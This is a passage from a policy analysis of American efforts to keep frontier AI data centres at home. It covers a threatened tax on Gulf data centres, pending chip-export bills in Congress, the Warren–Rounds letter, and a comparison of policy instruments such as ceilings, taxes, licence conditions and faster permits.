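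Congress could target a tax narrowly, for example by applying it only to clusters above a certain size and exempting ordinary cloud services. Tax law already favours building at home, because companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately if they use it in the United States, but generally have to spread the deduction over several years if they use it abroad. Congress could widen that difference without creating a new tax.

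### The reaction in the Gulf

The Gulf business press took the threat seriously. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) said the threat added "policy risk" to a $153 billion regional pipeline of data centres.

Most of that $153 billion is for projects that are still only planned. A month earlier, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the pipeline as almost entirely at the design stage. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the money would pay for about three gigawatts. If MEED's total leaves out the chips, which make up most of the cost, it could pay for as much as 15 gigawatts.

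The threat of a tax can disrupt a project more at the design stage than later. A company that has already spent billions on a campus will probably finish it and pay the tax, but one that is still designing its campus can wait a year or choose another country. The threat could therefore delay some American projects even if the tax never becomes law.

Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy and turmoil at Nvidia could give Gulf technology companies an edge. If Amazon had to pay a tax on a new data centre in Riyadh, for example, Saudi Arabia's Humain could build it and rent computing power to Amazon. Humain already has its own projects, including plans announced with Nvidia in October for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

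But this opportunity is limited because Gulf companies still need American permission for most of their chips, and American companies are among their most important potential customers. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as positioning themselves to win computing work that Silicon Valley might move abroad. A tax broad enough to cover rented computing power would threaten that plan, regardless of who owned the data centres.

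Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they rested on agreements between governments. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but pay more attention to who was using its chips.

### What Congress is considering

The Nvidia affair gave members of Congress a new argument for chip controls they already wanted. In the week before 18 November, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several chip bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

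| Bill | Main provision | Effect on a Gulf data centre | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers must offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries | Little, because the Gulf states are not under an embargo | The Senate put it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version |
| Chip Security Act | Exported advanced chips must have a way to verify their location | Officials could check that its chips were still there | Introduced in May 2025; supporters want it in this year's defence bill |
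| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress can review and block chip sales to China and other adversaries | None on sales to Gulf buyers | A House committee approved it in January 2026; supporters want it in this year's defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Allies face pressure to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China | None directly | Supporters want it in this year's defence bill |

None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

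Only the Chip Security Act would make much difference to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. It would help to detect smuggling, but it would not limit how many chips a company could put there. It might make officials more willing to approve Gulf sites, because they would have less reason to fear losing track of the chips.

The AI OVERWATCH Act could also help American companies to build in the Gulf. As introduced, it exempted trusted American companies from needing a licence to send chips to countries that are not adversaries. Its sponsor, the Republican Brian Mast, wanted Congress to treat chip sales to China more like arms sales, which it can already review.

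The MATCH Act would affect the Gulf only indirectly. If it slowed China's chip production, replacing American chips with Chinese ones would be even harder, and Washington would keep its leverage over Gulf governments for longer.

The GAIN AI Act would keep more chips at home if Congress extended it to the Gulf. Nvidia would then have to offer Qatar's 300,000 chips to American buyers first. The Americans would probably take them in a shortage, which would delay the data centres in Qatar, but the rule would make almost no difference when chips were plentiful.

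Some senators raised this concern when Trump announced the first Gulf agreements. On 16 May 2025, Senator Warner's office (2025) warned that the deals would deprive American developers of chips, and that data centres "that would otherwise be built in America" would go to the Middle East. Schumer and Elizabeth Warren also led a letter asking the administration to reconsider (Senate Democrats, *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’*).

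The effect on American supply was probably smaller than the statement implies. The draft UAE quota of 500,000 chips a year would fill about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, while American builders have already started on roughly 25 gigawatts due in 2027. If chips were the only limit on American construction, sending that many to the UAE would slow it by about 5 or 6 per cent.

Hancock quotes the view that Congress has "limited direct power" because the executive branch grants export licences. That is true of individual shipments, but Congress can change the law that BIS applies. Trump could veto the change, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

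### The Warren and Rounds letter

The clearest request from Congress to keep AI computing at home came before Trump's tax threat. On 31 July 2025, Warren and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the rule meant to replace the Diffusion rule. Warren and Rounds (2025) wanted it to give companies a reason to keep at home more than half of the computing power on which they train frontier models. They also wanted strong security requirements for data centres abroad.

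The senators compared AI with industries that America had created and then lost. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. They feared that foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad in the same way, along with the jobs and the ability to develop AI for the armed forces.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because data centres are easier to replace than chip factories. But a laboratory that loses its largest training cluster may not be able to wait a few years for another.

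The senators' proposal was looser than the Diffusion rule in one way. Taken literally, it would let a laboratory put 49 per cent of its training chips in Abu Dhabi, whereas the rule would have required permission for the largest training runs there. The senators agreed with critics that the rule was "overly complicated and burdensome", so they may have wanted something simpler.

The lawmakers wrote eight days after Trump announced a plan to export more American AI technology to allies and partners, according to *Lawmakers Call for Robust Export Controls in AI Regulations*. The administration followed its own plan. BIS has since issued rules on the UAE and on remote access, but neither requires companies to keep a majority of their training in the United States.

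The senators may soon have more influence. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles export controls, so she is the obvious candidate to chair it in January. Trump would also find it awkward to veto a bill to keep data centres in America after threatening to tax those abroad.

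### Ways to keep frontier work at home

| Instrument | What it binds | How a company could respond | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the share abroad | Where a company's chips are | Build more at home, or rent chips that a Gulf company owns | Companies with few chips, and the host state |
| Tax | The cost of building abroad | Pay, raise prices, or rent from a local owner | American companies and their foreign customers |
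| Licence condition | Who gets the chips and how they use them | Accept the condition, or build where it needs no licence | Operators, who have to prove they comply, and BIS |
| Matching investment | The host state's money | Build in both countries | Gulf investors, who also own what they pay for |
| Faster permits in America | American officials | Build sooner at home, and still build abroad | Neighbours and perhaps other electricity users |

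A ceiling works even when building abroad is very profitable, because a company can't pay to exceed it. But a ceiling on all chips doesn't necessarily keep frontier training at home. Even the Diffusion rule's 7 per cent limit would have left a hyperscaler enough chips in the UAE for a very large training run. Warren and Rounds counted only the chips used to train frontier models, which is a better measure for this purpose, though a company can switch a chip between frontier training and other work overnight.

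The Carnegie study gives a rough idea of how high a tax would have to be to cancel the advantage of building in the UAE. Before the war with Iran, it valued a 100-megawatt data centre there at about $350 million more than an American one. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the site would cost $5 billion to build, so a one-off tax of 7 per cent of that cost would be enough. An extra year's wait to open in America would cost the company another $543 million, raising the required tax to about 18 per cent. Once the study included the costs of war, the UAE site had no advantage even without a tax.

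A tax would do less to move work that has to be done in the region. A bank in Riyadh that must keep its data in Saudi Arabia can't use a data centre in West Virginia, so its cloud provider would pay the tax and charge the bank more, or lose the contract to a local company. In *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) favour building with foreign partners instead, and also want technology companies and politicians to rebuild Americans' trust in AI.

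BIS could use a licence condition to let an American company serve customers from Abu Dhabi but forbid it to train frontier models there. It would first have to restore the licence requirement for American companies in the UAE. Inspectors would also need records of what the chips had run.

Matching investment doesn't restrict where anyone trains a model. The UAE could pay for five gigawatts in Texas, and OpenAI could still train its next model in Abu Dhabi. At most, the policy ensures that America gains capacity as the UAE does, and some of the Emirati money might have been invested there anyway.

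Faster permits would remove the best reason to train a model abroad, which is to start sooner. They would help a company operating anywhere abroad, including Finland, without harming its business there. At an event in July 2026, Trump described another way to save time, letting companies build their own power plants, according to a transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). But such a company would still need a community willing to accept it, and Washington can't order a county in Ohio to do so.
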